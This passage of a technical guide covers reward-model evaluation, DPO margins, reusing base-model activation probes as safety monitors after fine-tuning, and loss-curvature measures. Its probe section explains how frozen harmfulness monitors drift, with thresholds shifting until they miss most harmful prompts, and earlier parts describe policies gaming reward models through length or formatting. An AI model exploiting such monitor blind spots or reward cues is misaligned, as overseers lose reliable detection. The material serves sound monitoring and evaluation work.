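Accuracy would be more informative if a reward model's errors were independent random noise. With normally distributed rewards and noise, an accuracy of 75% would mean that the noise varies as much as the true reward, and that about half of any gain in score from selection is a gain in true reward. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared this prediction with experiments. The researchers trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, and used each in turn as a substitute for human judgment of the other nine. Accuracy correlated with the quality of the resulting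 policy at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO. Reward models of similar accuracy still produced quite different policies, and some results departed clearly from the noise prediction. The 90 pairings come from only ten reward models, so they are far from 90 independent tests.

The same experiments suggest that the best pairs to test on depend on the optimization method. Accuracy was most predictive for PPO when the preferred response ranked near the top and the rejected one in the middle, while pairs from the middle and the bottom worked better for best-of-n. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's stronger optimization, which moves the policy into the range of high-scoring responses.

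### Same ranking, almost no gradient

Accuracy also doesn't measure the distance between scores. Suppose a policy answers a prompt with response A or B about half the time each, and almost never with response C. Two reward models rank A over B over C, and both use the full range from −1 to 1.

| | A | B | C | Variance of scores under the policy | Push toward A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
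| Second reward model | 1 | 0.98 | −1 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

The last column gives the slope of the expected reward with respect to A's logit, the number the model turns into A's probability. This slope is A's probability times the difference between A's score and the average score. Both reward models have perfect accuracy, but the second pushes the policy toward A only a fiftieth as hard. Rescaling the second model's scores to the usual range wouldn't help, because they already fill it.

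Longer training wouldn't fully close the gap if the run has a KL penalty. With β = 0.05, the best policy gives A almost every time under the first reward model but only 60% of the time under the second, where the small extra reward doesn't justify moving further from the reference model. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation would restore the difference between A and B here, but it would also magnify any noise in scores this close together.

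Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to gain a given amount of reward grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth of its value therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The result holds for the true reward as well as the reward model's score.

Razin and colleagues tested the idea by training the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia with six reward models, using another reward model as the true reward. One of the six was artificial, built to rank every pair correctly but give scores that were close together. After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with the spread of scores and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of spread and accuracy, with accuracy measured on both the policy's responses and others, correlated best, at 0.94. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial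 model, and the researchers note that higher accuracy isn't always a bad sign. In the first couple of epochs, training with some of the learned reward models increased the true reward more than training on it directly. With longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner under a learned reward model and could decline.

A wide spread isn't sufficient either. Among four public reward models, the one with the widest spread produced the largest gains in its own score, but not the largest gains in true reward, because its accuracy was low. The best of the four depended on the policy, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every team.

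Some ranking errors even speed up learning. Suppose a policy gives an excellent response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The gradient on a response's logit is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.014 for the excellent response and 0.37 for the mediocre one. Training on the true reward therefore mostly strengthens the mediocre response at first. If a reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, training strengthens only the excellent response. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove in a simplified setting that avoiding the mediocre response can prevent an arbitrarily long delay in learning.

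They used this idea to improve the accuracy metric by not counting an error when every rejected response scores below the policy's average, since such responses rarely gain probability. In one of the larger tests available, they tried 13 reward models on each of four policies, with three runs per combination. The new metric usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. Wen and colleagues probably found a stronger relation because their reward models differed only in label noise, while these 13 differed in many ways.

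### Checking the reasons as well as the labels

Some reward models write out a comparison of two responses before choosing one, so a team can check their reasons as well as their choices. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved steadily. With RRM-32B, the reward also rose, but the policy's benchmark scores collapsed. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. For example, a model might correctly prefer the more sympathetic reply, but because of its bullet points, so a policy can learn to add bullet points without becoming more sympathetic.

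Lai and colleagues then counted a choice as correct only if the reasons matched as well. Across the three benchmarks, this stricter score correlated with policy performance at 0.92 to 0.96 (0.947 on HelpSteer3), while ordinary accuracy correlated at 0.22 to 0.38. These figures appear to rest on about seven policies, all trained from Qwen3-8B, and the one that collapsed strongly affects the correlations. For the other six, the published HelpSteer3 results give a correlation of 0.90 for the stricter score and 0.81 for ordinary accuracy. Most of the contrast therefore comes from one failure that ordinary accuracy did not reveal, which is an important case but not enough to establish a general rule.

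The training experiments are better evidence that reasons matter. An 8-billion-parameter reward model rewarded for matching reasons as well as labels had almost the same HelpSteer3 accuracy as one rewarded for labels alone (73.1% and 72.9%). But the policy trained with the first model averaged 59.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 57.6 for the policy trained with the second. Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches, which remains a concern, although the researchers checked its judgments against human annotators.

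Length is another cue that a policy can exploit. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, found that a reward model with a higher score on the original RewardBench didn't necessarily give better results after RLHF. It also found that a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, while one trained with a 72-billion-parameter reward model kept length much more stable.

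The evidence is weaker still for individual preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models recognize which of two good answers meets a particular user's criteria. Across six reward models, the benchmark's rank correlation with policy quality was only 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, well within what chance could produce. The least accurate reward model gave the second-best results in both tests. The benchmark still predicted policy quality better than two earlier personalized benchmarks, and the paper describes it as strongly correlated with policy quality. But even for best-of-n, the 0.87 that Malik and colleagues found doesn't carry over to every task and set of reward models.

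### Choosing a reward model for a run

A team that only wants to select among sampled answers can reasonably start with reward models' benchmark scores for its domain. For reinforcement learning, it can use the benchmark to rule out very weak reward models, but it needs another way to choose among the rest. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to a model from the same lineage as the policy, rather than downloading the high-scoring model.

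The team can then sample responses from the starting policy, perhaps eight for each of a few hundred training prompts. After putting all the candidates' scores on the same scale, it can compare how widely each candidate's scores vary within a prompt. People or a trusted judge should label pairs of these responses, including pairs near the top in quality. A candidate with good accuracy but very little spread may train the policy slowly, while an inaccurate one with a wide spread may quickly train it in the wrong direction.

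The last step is a short training run with each of the two or three best candidates, using the same settings and a separate judge. This takes much more compute than computing a benchmark score, but it tests the combination of reward model, policy and algorithm that the team will use.

### Margins in direct preference optimization

DPO has no separate reward model to check, but its training logs often include a "reward accuracy" and a margin. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) gives the loss, which for a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ is

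$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function. Each term inside the brackets is a response's implicit reward, and the difference between them is the margin. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin. The loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, provided the rejected one falls faster.

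Suppose the preferred answer to a question is "No" and the rejected one is "Never", with β = 0.1.

| | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Probability after training | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.899 |
| Implicit reward after training | −0.11 | −0.53 | 0.06 |

The margin has risen from 0 to 0.42, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.51, and reward accuracy on this pair is 100%. But "No" is only a third as likely as before, and the model now answers "Yes" about 90% of the time. This effect is known as likelihood displacement, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) illustrates it with the same three words.

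The problem persists in recent work. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes a tendency for the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected response to fall toward zero, and says that theory only partly explains why. Similarity between the two responses may contribute. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single training step on one pair also raised the probability of responses similar to the preferred one. Lowering the probability of a rejected response could, by the same mechanism, lower that of a similar preferred one.

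*ACPO* (2026) reports a DPO run on a vision-language model in which the preferred response's implicit reward rose briefly and then fell to about 2, while the rejected response's fell to −25. Almost all of the margin of 27 therefore came from making the rejected response less likely. By the usual definition, an implicit reward of 2 means that the preferred response was still more likely than at the start, so this case is milder than the one in the table.

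A team using DPO should plot the preferred response's implicit reward on held-out pairs separately from the margin. A value below zero means that the response has become less likely than under the reference model. Even when the value is positive, the policy may rarely write that response. If the preferred response's probability rises from 1% to 2% and the rejected one's falls from 50% to 40%, the margin and the preferred response's implicit reward are both positive, but the policy still gives the rejected response 20 times as often. The team therefore also needs a separate judge to score the policy's responses to new prompts.

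## Reusing probes trained on the base model

Reward scores and DPO margins depend on the text a model writes or the probability it assigns to text. A probe, such as the harmfulness probe in the six-row grid, uses the model's internal activations. Recent studies suggest that after further training, a probe fitted to the base model often still ranks prompts well, though not for every label or every position in the prompt. Its alarm threshold is less reliable, because false alarms can increase many times over while AUC barely changes.

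### What stays fixed when a team keeps a probe

To fit a probe, a researcher runs labeled prompts through a model, records the activations at one layer, and trains a classifier to predict the label. For a prompt with activations x, a linear probe gives the score

$$s(x) = w \cdot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + b$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each activation over the training prompts, w is a list of weights and b is an offset. The probe flags a prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. Someone who keeps all of these numbers while training continues is assuming that the label still corresponds to the same direction in the activations, and that the scores stay in the same range. AUC tests the direction but not the range.

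Further training can make a probe's labels wrong if they describe the model's behavior, such as whether it will give in to a user's mistaken opinion. Labels that describe only the prompt, such as whether it is harmful, stay correct. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) moved probes between models from different developers using a rotation fitted on 600 unlabeled sentences. In their main tests of prompt properties, the moved probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance AUC. The AUC of a logistic probe for giving in to users fell from 0.82 to 0.62, partly because the two models gave in on different prompts.

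### Rotation with little loss of AUC

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, by Marios Tsatsos, is the most direct test of a reused harmfulness probe. It covers four base models and two successors of each: a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base on about 800,000 samples, and an instruction-tuned chat model from the base model's developer. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words, such as a safe question about how to kill a Python process and an unsafe one about how to kill a person. Tsatsos then tested each probe on types of prompt that it had not been trained on.

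The study also measured how far the *safety direction* moved. This is the direction from the average activations on safe prompts to the average on unsafe ones. In the table, "frozen" is the base model's probe applied unchanged to the successor, and "refitted" is a new probe trained on the successor.

| Base model | AUC on the base | Distilled: rotation | Distilled: frozen / refitted AUC | Instruction-tuned: rotation | Instruction-tuned: frozen / refitted AUC |
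|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 35° | 0.875 / 0.881 | 34° | 0.872 / 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35° | 0.897 / 0.930 | 24° | 0.925 / 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31° | 0.903 / 0.923 | 17° | 0.926 / 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 31° | 0.942 / 0.958 | 17° | 0.938 / 0.948 |

The safety direction rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the frozen probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change. With 450 prompts, the uncertainty is as large as ±0.04 for one of the models, so a loss of a few points is possible in any single case. The refitted probes did better than the frozen ones in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. The classes had become slightly easier to separate in the successors, which partly masked the frozen probe's shortfall.

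A direction can rotate without lowering a frozen probe's AUC. Suppose that in the base model the two classes differ by 2 units along one axis, with a spread of 1 in every direction, and the probe measures only that axis. Its AUC is 0.92. Further training then adds a difference of 1.15 along a perpendicular axis. This rotates the safety direction by 30°, but the frozen probe still measures a separation of 2, so its AUC is still 0.92. A probe refitted to use both axes would have a separation of 2.31 and an AUC of 0.95. The frozen probe keeps 2/2.31 = 87% of the available separation, which is the cosine of 30°.

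The same holds for any rotation of two equally round clouds of points. If d′ is the distance between the class averages in units of the spread, then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad \frac{d'_{\text{frozen}}}{d'_{\text{refitted}}} = \cos\theta$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and θ is the angle of rotation. For the distilled models, the cosines were 0.82 to 0.86, but the frozen probes kept 0.88 to 0.98 of the separation. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation lay in directions that don't affect the probe's score. This explanation is tentative, since it rests on four models and the instruction-tuned successors showed no consistent pattern. In any case, even the full cosine loss would look small in AUC. A rotation of 35° would take a probe from 0.93 to 0.89.

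A large angle between a reused probe and the new model's own probe is, by itself, a poor reason to discard the reused probe. The safety direction rotated about as much as 38 control directions that Tsatsos built from unrelated labels, such as whether the prompt begins with "How". Alpman and Altun found an even larger mismatch on a set of math problems. The reused probe and the new model's own probe had a cosine of only about 0.13, but the reused probe kept about 95% of its above-chance AUC.

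Neither study provides much evidence about reinforcement learning. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tried checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning alone and found that their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's. The probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002, but the model had changed so little that this barely tested whether the probe could be reused. A team running GRPO could also see a stable AUC because its model has barely changed, so it should log how far the activations have moved.

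### How much the words alone reveal

A probe can have a high AUC because harmful prompts tend to contain certain words. To check for this, Tsatsos trained classifiers on the text of the XSTest prompts alone. The best one, which counted short sequences of characters, had an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 for the probes. The activations therefore provided information on XSTest that simple text features did not.

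The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that sound harmful but aren't, plus some toxic ones. The text classifier's AUC was 0.64, and the probes' ranged from 0.67 to 0.84. At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but they also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded alarming, so they were partly detecting the appearance of harm. A stable AUC on this kind of probe could therefore show only that the model still represents alarming vocabulary, not that it recognizes dangerous requests.

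### Probes that did go stale

The largest test so far, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), had much less reassuring results. It fitted linear probes to two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and applied them after 12 kinds of update. Some updates only quantized the model, which stores its weights at lower precision. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the weights. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in only 1% to 3% of the quantization tests, but in 43% to 54% of the fine-tuning tests. After fine-tuning, about one probe in seven had an AUC below 0.70.

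The damage depended heavily on the label. These figures cover all the updates together.

| Label | Median AUC before | Median change | Tests with a drop of at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt contains personal information | 0.85 | −0.089 | 57% |
| Prompt is harmful | 0.95 | −0.024 | 36% |
| Situation is high-stakes (synthetic prompts) | 0.98 | −0.014 | 21% |
| Safe or unsafe XSTest prompt | 0.99 | −0.005 | 8% |

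Tsatsos trained only on XSTest, the most stable of Duan's four labels, so the good transfer in that study may not extend to other labels. XSTest probes can also lose accuracy after fine-tuning. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests, and 256 examples were enough to lower the accuracy of ordinary XSTest probes by 8.1 points.

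When a frozen probe gets worse, the model may have lost the information or only moved it. Refitting the probe on the updated model helps tell these apart. In 42 of Duan's cases, refitting recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the information had mostly moved. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), a study of how to verify explanations of a model's activations, found both kinds of failure. In one experiment, freshly trained probes also lost accuracy, which showed the information was gone. In another, probes matched to a model that was still training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps, and rotating the activations back corrected only about half of that drift.

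A frozen probe's AUC can fall because the probe is correctly detecting a change in the model. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on synthetic documents about an invented reality. They fitted truth probes to the original Qwen3-14B and used them to separate statements about real things from statements about fictional ones. The AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 when they trained the chat model on the documents directly, but only to 0.75 when they trained the base model and added the resulting weight change to the chat model. However, the directly trained model had also begun to treat fiction as fact in its answers, giving the fictional Tyrell Corporation a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%. The lower AUC may therefore partly reflect a real change in what the model represents as true. On Llama-3.3-70B, the same kind of probe's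 AUC fell by at most two points.

### Where in the prompt the probe is applied

A language model has a separate set of activations at every token, and further training doesn't change them all equally. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on the task of judging whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. The prompt gave the text, then asked the question. Laubrock fitted probes on the tokens of the text and on the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer.

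Between the base and post-trained versions, probes at the text tokens lost at most 0.15 in d′ on average at any depth. Probes at the last token lost 0.7 to 1.9 on average in the upper third of the network. A loss of 1 would lower the AUC of a probe with a d′ of 2.5 from 0.96 to 0.86. The text-token result is less certain than it looks, because many of those probes separated the texts almost perfectly and could have lost some separation without it showing. On the short chat messages, where this was less of a problem, the largest loss was still only 0.16.

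This difference in position could help explain why the other studies disagree. Duan used the last token of a prompt in chat format, and many of those probes no longer worked well after training. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the plain prompt, with no chat format and no question after it, and AUC did not drop much. The studies also differ in their labels and in the training they tested, so position is probably only part of the reason.

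Laubrock's results also show that a model can represent something without using it. Probes separated human from AI texts well in every model, with a median d′ of 1.35 on chat messages, 2.66 on newspaper articles and 3.70 on textbook summaries. The models' own answers were often near chance or worse. After post-training, Qwen3-8B's answers on the newspaper articles had a d′ of −1.01, meaning it tended to rate human texts as more likely than AI texts to be AI-written. Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34 on average across the six model families.

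Laubrock copied activations from one version of a model into another to find where this change took place. Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter model, judged textbook summaries with a d′ of 0.43 in its base version and −0.04 after supervised fine-tuning. Halfway up the network, replacing the base model's activations for the text with the fine-tuned model's made no difference to its answers, but replacing its activations for the question lowered its d′ to −0.42. The text activations carried part of the change at lower layers in Apertus, but none at any layer in a second model. A team that monitored only a probe on the text tokens could easily have missed that the answers were getting worse.

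Post-training can also close the gap between what a model represents and how it answers. Probes for the truth of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were perfect or nearly perfect in every model, but several base models answered badly until post-training fixed this. A steady AUC for the team's harmfulness probe therefore doesn't show that the model will still refuse harmful requests, so the team has to test refusals separately.

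### Carrying a probe through pretraining

Probes can also help during pretraining, when testing every checkpoint on full benchmarks is slow. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using only its activations on the question. One probe was a small transformer that read activations from many layers. When fitted to the OLMo 3 7B checkpoint at 200,000 steps, it had an average AUC of 0.76 on that checkpoint and 0.75 on the last one. Another probe, which learned small adjustments to the model's own weights, fell from 0.67 to 0.57 between the same checkpoints. Liu and colleagues attribute this decline to changes in the model's weights that made the learned adjustments obsolete.

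A linear probe did little better than chance, with an average AUC of 0.58 at 800,000 steps. Fitting to the model's loss did no better. The transformer probe reduced the time per checkpoint from 0.78 hours to 0.05. Some of its stability may come from the questions rather than the model. Hard questions stay hard across checkpoints, so a probe that had only learned which questions are hard would also rank later checkpoints' answers fairly well. Comparing the transformer probe with a text-only classifier would show how much of its accuracy depends on the activations.

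### Moving feature dictionaries to a chat model

Researchers also reuse a more elaborate tool, the *sparse autoencoder*. It learns a dictionary of features from a model's activations and approximates each new set of activations as a combination of a few of those features. To test a dictionary on another model, researchers replace the activations at one layer with this approximation and measure how much worse the model predicts text.

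The first results were encouraging. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, found that dictionaries trained on the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B worked nearly as well on the chat versions as dictionaries trained on the chat versions. Tsatsos reports that on Mistral, the base dictionary preserved 98.85% of the chat model's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for the chat dictionary. The method failed on Gemma v1 2B, and also on activations of unusual size, such as those at the first token. These activations were less than 1% of the total, but they caused errors that spread to later tokens.

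Work published in 2026 mostly supports reusing probes trained on the base model. Tsatsos cites a comparison across Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 in which dictionaries trained on the base models reconstructed chat activations 7% to 8% worse. The base models' features were still relevant in the chat models but activated in different patterns. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, and found that the base dictionary worked about as well as the instruction-tuned model's own dictionary in every layer except the deepest. This exception fits Laubrock's finding that probes transfer worst in upper layers at the answer position.

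A feature's meaning can change between the base model and the chat model even if reconstruction is just as accurate. For example, a feature that was active on insults in the base model might be active on both insults and refusals in the chat model. A researcher who relied on the feature's old name would then misread it.

A frozen dictionary is still useful for measuring change. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) fine-tunes Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and keeps its dictionary fixed so that any change in the features must come from the model. But a fixed dictionary has no entries for new features. Crosscoders address this by learning one dictionary from both the base and fine-tuned models, which shows the features they share. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses crosscoders to look for concepts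 that appear or change during fine-tuning.

### Why a stable AUC is not enough

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If further training moves every score by the same amount, AUC stays the same but the number of prompts above a fixed threshold changes. Suppose harmless prompts score 0 on average and harmful ones score 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the probe flags anything above 1.

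| Average scores, harmless and harmful | AUC | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 0.92 | 16% | 84% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.92 | 50% | 98% |
| −1 and 1 | 0.92 | 2% | 50% |

A downward shift in probe scores may be more dangerous than an upward one, because people can mistake fewer alarms for an improvement. The relative change in the flag rate is larger for stricter thresholds. For example, if a probe flags 1% of harmless prompts and their scores rise by one standard deviation, it will flag 9%.

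Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found the same thing in real models. They set each probe to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied it unchanged after 16 public model updates. The first group of nine tests mostly replaced base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and false alarms at least doubled in eight of them. In the worst case, false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC fell from 0.917 to 0.911. The second group of nine mostly updated models that were already post-trained, and false alarms at least doubled in two. The groups also used different prompts and formats, so we can't tell how much the type of update mattered.

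One update in the second group lowered the probe's scores. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, false alarms fell to about 6% of their previous rate, and the share of harmful prompts flagged fell from 74% to 37%. AUC changed by only 0.004, so a team tracking AUC alone would not have noticed that its probe now missed most harmful prompts.

The same problem appears in work that wasn't mainly about thresholds. On Tsatsos's base models, probes flagged 29% to 42% of alarming but harmless prompts. The same probes flagged 38% to 68% of them on the distilled models, though AUC on the same benchmark changed by at most 0.04. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the weights of an OLMo checkpoint, which cut its real score from 0.50 to 0.29. Their probe still ranked the questions fairly well, with its AUC falling only from 0.79 to 0.76, but it predicted a score of 0.46 and so missed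 most of the decline.

The threshold is easy to reset. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. This returned the false alarm rate to its target in all nine tests of the first group. They also tried a quick check that uses only the average and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores. Across all the layers they tested in the first group, this check caught 92% of the cases where the false alarm rate had doubled or halved, while a check based on drops in AUC caught 2%. The quick check raised no warning in 90% of the remaining cases.

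Repairing a probe's direction doesn't fix its threshold. Duan used unlabeled prompts to map the new model's activations back toward the base model's. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, counting a case as repaired if it recovered half of the lost AUC or reached an AUC of 0.70. Shire and Kim tried two maps of this kind, and the false alarm rate still missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with one map and in 13 of 27 with the other.

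### A procedure for reusing a probe

The team should first apply the frozen probe to the new model, with the original weights, averages and standard deviations. Some test prompts should come from a different source than the training prompts. In Laubrock's study, a probe trained on newspaper articles ranked chat messages the wrong way round in several models, even though the models hadn't changed.

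The next step is to refit the probe on the new model, using the same layer and training prompts. This gives a realistic ceiling for the frozen probe's performance and takes only a few hundred labeled prompts, with one pass through the model for each. A text-only classifier trained on the same prompts gives a floor.

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Text-only classifier | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
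| 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.73 | The old direction still works; the threshold needs checking |
| 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.73 | The information has moved; use the refitted probe |
| 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.73 | The new model separates the classes less well at this layer |
| 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 | The probe adds little to the words of the prompt |

If the team still has its labeled prompts, it may as well use the refitted probe as its monitor and keep the frozen one to measure drift. Alpman and Altun also consider retraining usually better when the original texts are available. If the team no longer has the prompts, the type of probe matters. When Alpman and Altun transferred probes between different models, one based on the difference between the class averages did better than logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.97 against 0.91 on XSTest.

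The threshold needs to be reset after every update, even if the probe is refitted, using harmless prompts like those users send. Alpman and Altun set a threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from another dataset, but the reused probe flagged 31% of the safe prompts in XSTest. A probe trained on the new model still flagged 27%, so most of the error came from the change of prompts. For a target false alarm rate of 1%, measuring the actual rate on 1,000 separate harmless prompts gives a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, and using 5,000 reduces it to 0.14.

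Finally, the team should repeat the comparison at the token positions relevant to its question. It can use the request's tokens to test whether the model still represents the request as harmful. To test whether that information affects the response, it should also fit a probe at the last token before the response, in the chat format that users will see, and compare the probe's scores with the model's behavior. If the probe identifies 95% of a set of harmful requests but the model now refuses only 60% of them, refitting the probe won't help, because the problem is in how the model uses what it represents.

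## Measuring the geometry of a loss that is no longer being minimized

The last diagnostic in the six-row grid, the local learning coefficient (LLC), measures how the next-token loss on pretraining text changes when the weights move slightly, but GRPO trains the model to raise a reward. The usual LLC estimator assumes that the current weights are at a minimum of the loss it measures, and after a change of objective they usually aren't. The estimate can then fall, or even turn negative, although the loss has the same shape as before.

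### Sharpness and the largest safe step

The *sharpness* of a loss is its curvature at the current weights in the direction where it curves most. Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. For the one-weight loss ½cw², the sharpness is c. If the learning rate is above 2/c, every gradient descent step overshoots the minimum and raises the loss.

*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet et al., 2026) describes how sharpness changes during training. At a constant learning rate η, sharpness usually rises until it is near 2/η and then fluctuates around that value. When a schedule lowers the learning rate, sharpness rises again, so a sharpness curve partly reflects the schedule. The 2/η limit applies only to the loss that training minimizes. Once a team switches to reinforcement learning, the pretraining loss can become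 much more curved without making training unstable. Low sharpness also isn't a reliable sign of quality, since flatter solutions generalize better in some settings and worse in others.

Computing sharpness exactly requires second derivatives, which many fast training kernels don't support, so most studies have used models with around 10 million parameters. Kalra and colleagues instead look for the smallest learning rate at which the next training step would raise the loss, and divide 2 by it. Computing this *critical sharpness* takes five or six forward passes. They measured it for OLMo-2 7B during pretraining and the shorter stage after it, and it rose through most of both.

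The same search works with two losses. *Relative critical sharpness* is 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which a step on one loss would raise another. It depends on slope as well as curvature. In the earlier two-weight example, training on L moves the weights along a diagonal, and the diagnostic D has a sharpness of 1 everywhere. But D's relative critical sharpness is 2 at t = 0, 3 at t = 0.25 and 6 at t = 0.4. From t = 0.5 it is infinite, because any step on L then raises D. After pretraining, when the slope of the web-text loss is close to zero, relative critical sharpness could be very large even if that loss has little curvature. It is useful for measuring how large an update can be before it damages the fit to web text, but a rise doesn't show that the loss has become more curved.

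Kalra and colleagues used relative critical sharpness to choose a data mixture. They computed updates for OLMo-2 7B from mixtures of web text and math, without applying them. When the mixture was mostly math, relative critical sharpness was about ten times as high on web text as on other tasks. When it was nearly all web text, the math and general-knowledge tests were the most sensitive. The curves crossed at about 70% web text, the mixture that allowed the largest learning rate before any of these losses rose. The researchers then trained on a billion tokens with various mixtures and learning rates, and about 60% web text gave the best balance between math and general knowledge. The two percentages are close, but they come from a single model, and both losses were next-token losses. The researchers mention reinforcement learning objectives as a possible use but did not test one.

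### The local learning coefficient

Sharpness describes one direction. The LLC describes how much room there is around a minimum in all directions together. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it through the volume V(ε) of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

apart from a possible logarithmic factor, and the exponent λ is the LLC. For the loss w₁² + w₂², the LLC is 1, so halving ε halves the area. For w₁²w₂⁴, it is ¼, and halving ε removes only 16% of the area, because the loss stays at zero all along both axes. An ordinary bowl in d dimensions has an LLC of d/2, and any direction in which the weights can move freely lowers it. Researchers therefore read a lower LLC as a simpler model.

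Some evidence supports this reading when the LLC is computed from the training loss. Lau and colleagues trained image classifiers with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum. Settings known to favor simpler solutions gave a lower LLC and higher test accuracy, even though most of the training losses had fallen to zero and could not be used to tell the runs apart.

Nobody can compute the volume directly for a large network, so researchers sample weights near the current ones, w*, and measure how much the loss rises:

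$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss of sampled nearby weights} - \text{loss at } w^*\big)$$

The sampler chooses weights w with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-n\beta L(w) - \tfrac{\kappa}{2}\,\|w - w^*\|^2\right)$$

Here nβ sets how strongly the sampler is weighted toward low loss, and κ sets how strongly it is pulled back toward w*. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty.) In practice, the sampler takes small gradient steps on batches of data and adds random noise to each step. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, test such samplers on deep linear networks, where the true LLC is known. They note that theory does not yet explain why these samplers recover as much local information as they do.

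Sharpness and the LLC depend on the loss and dataset as well as the weights. Suppose the loss is ½(w₁² + pw₂²), where the second weight matters only for code and p is the share of code in the data. The LLC is 0.5 when the data contains no code, because the second weight then has no effect on the loss, and 1 when it contains any. The estimated LLC changes more gradually. With nβ = 100 and κ = 1, it is 0.50 without code, 0.74 with 1% code and close to 1 when most of the data is code. So two teams could report different values for the same checkpoint because they sampled different text.

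### When the sampler slides downhill

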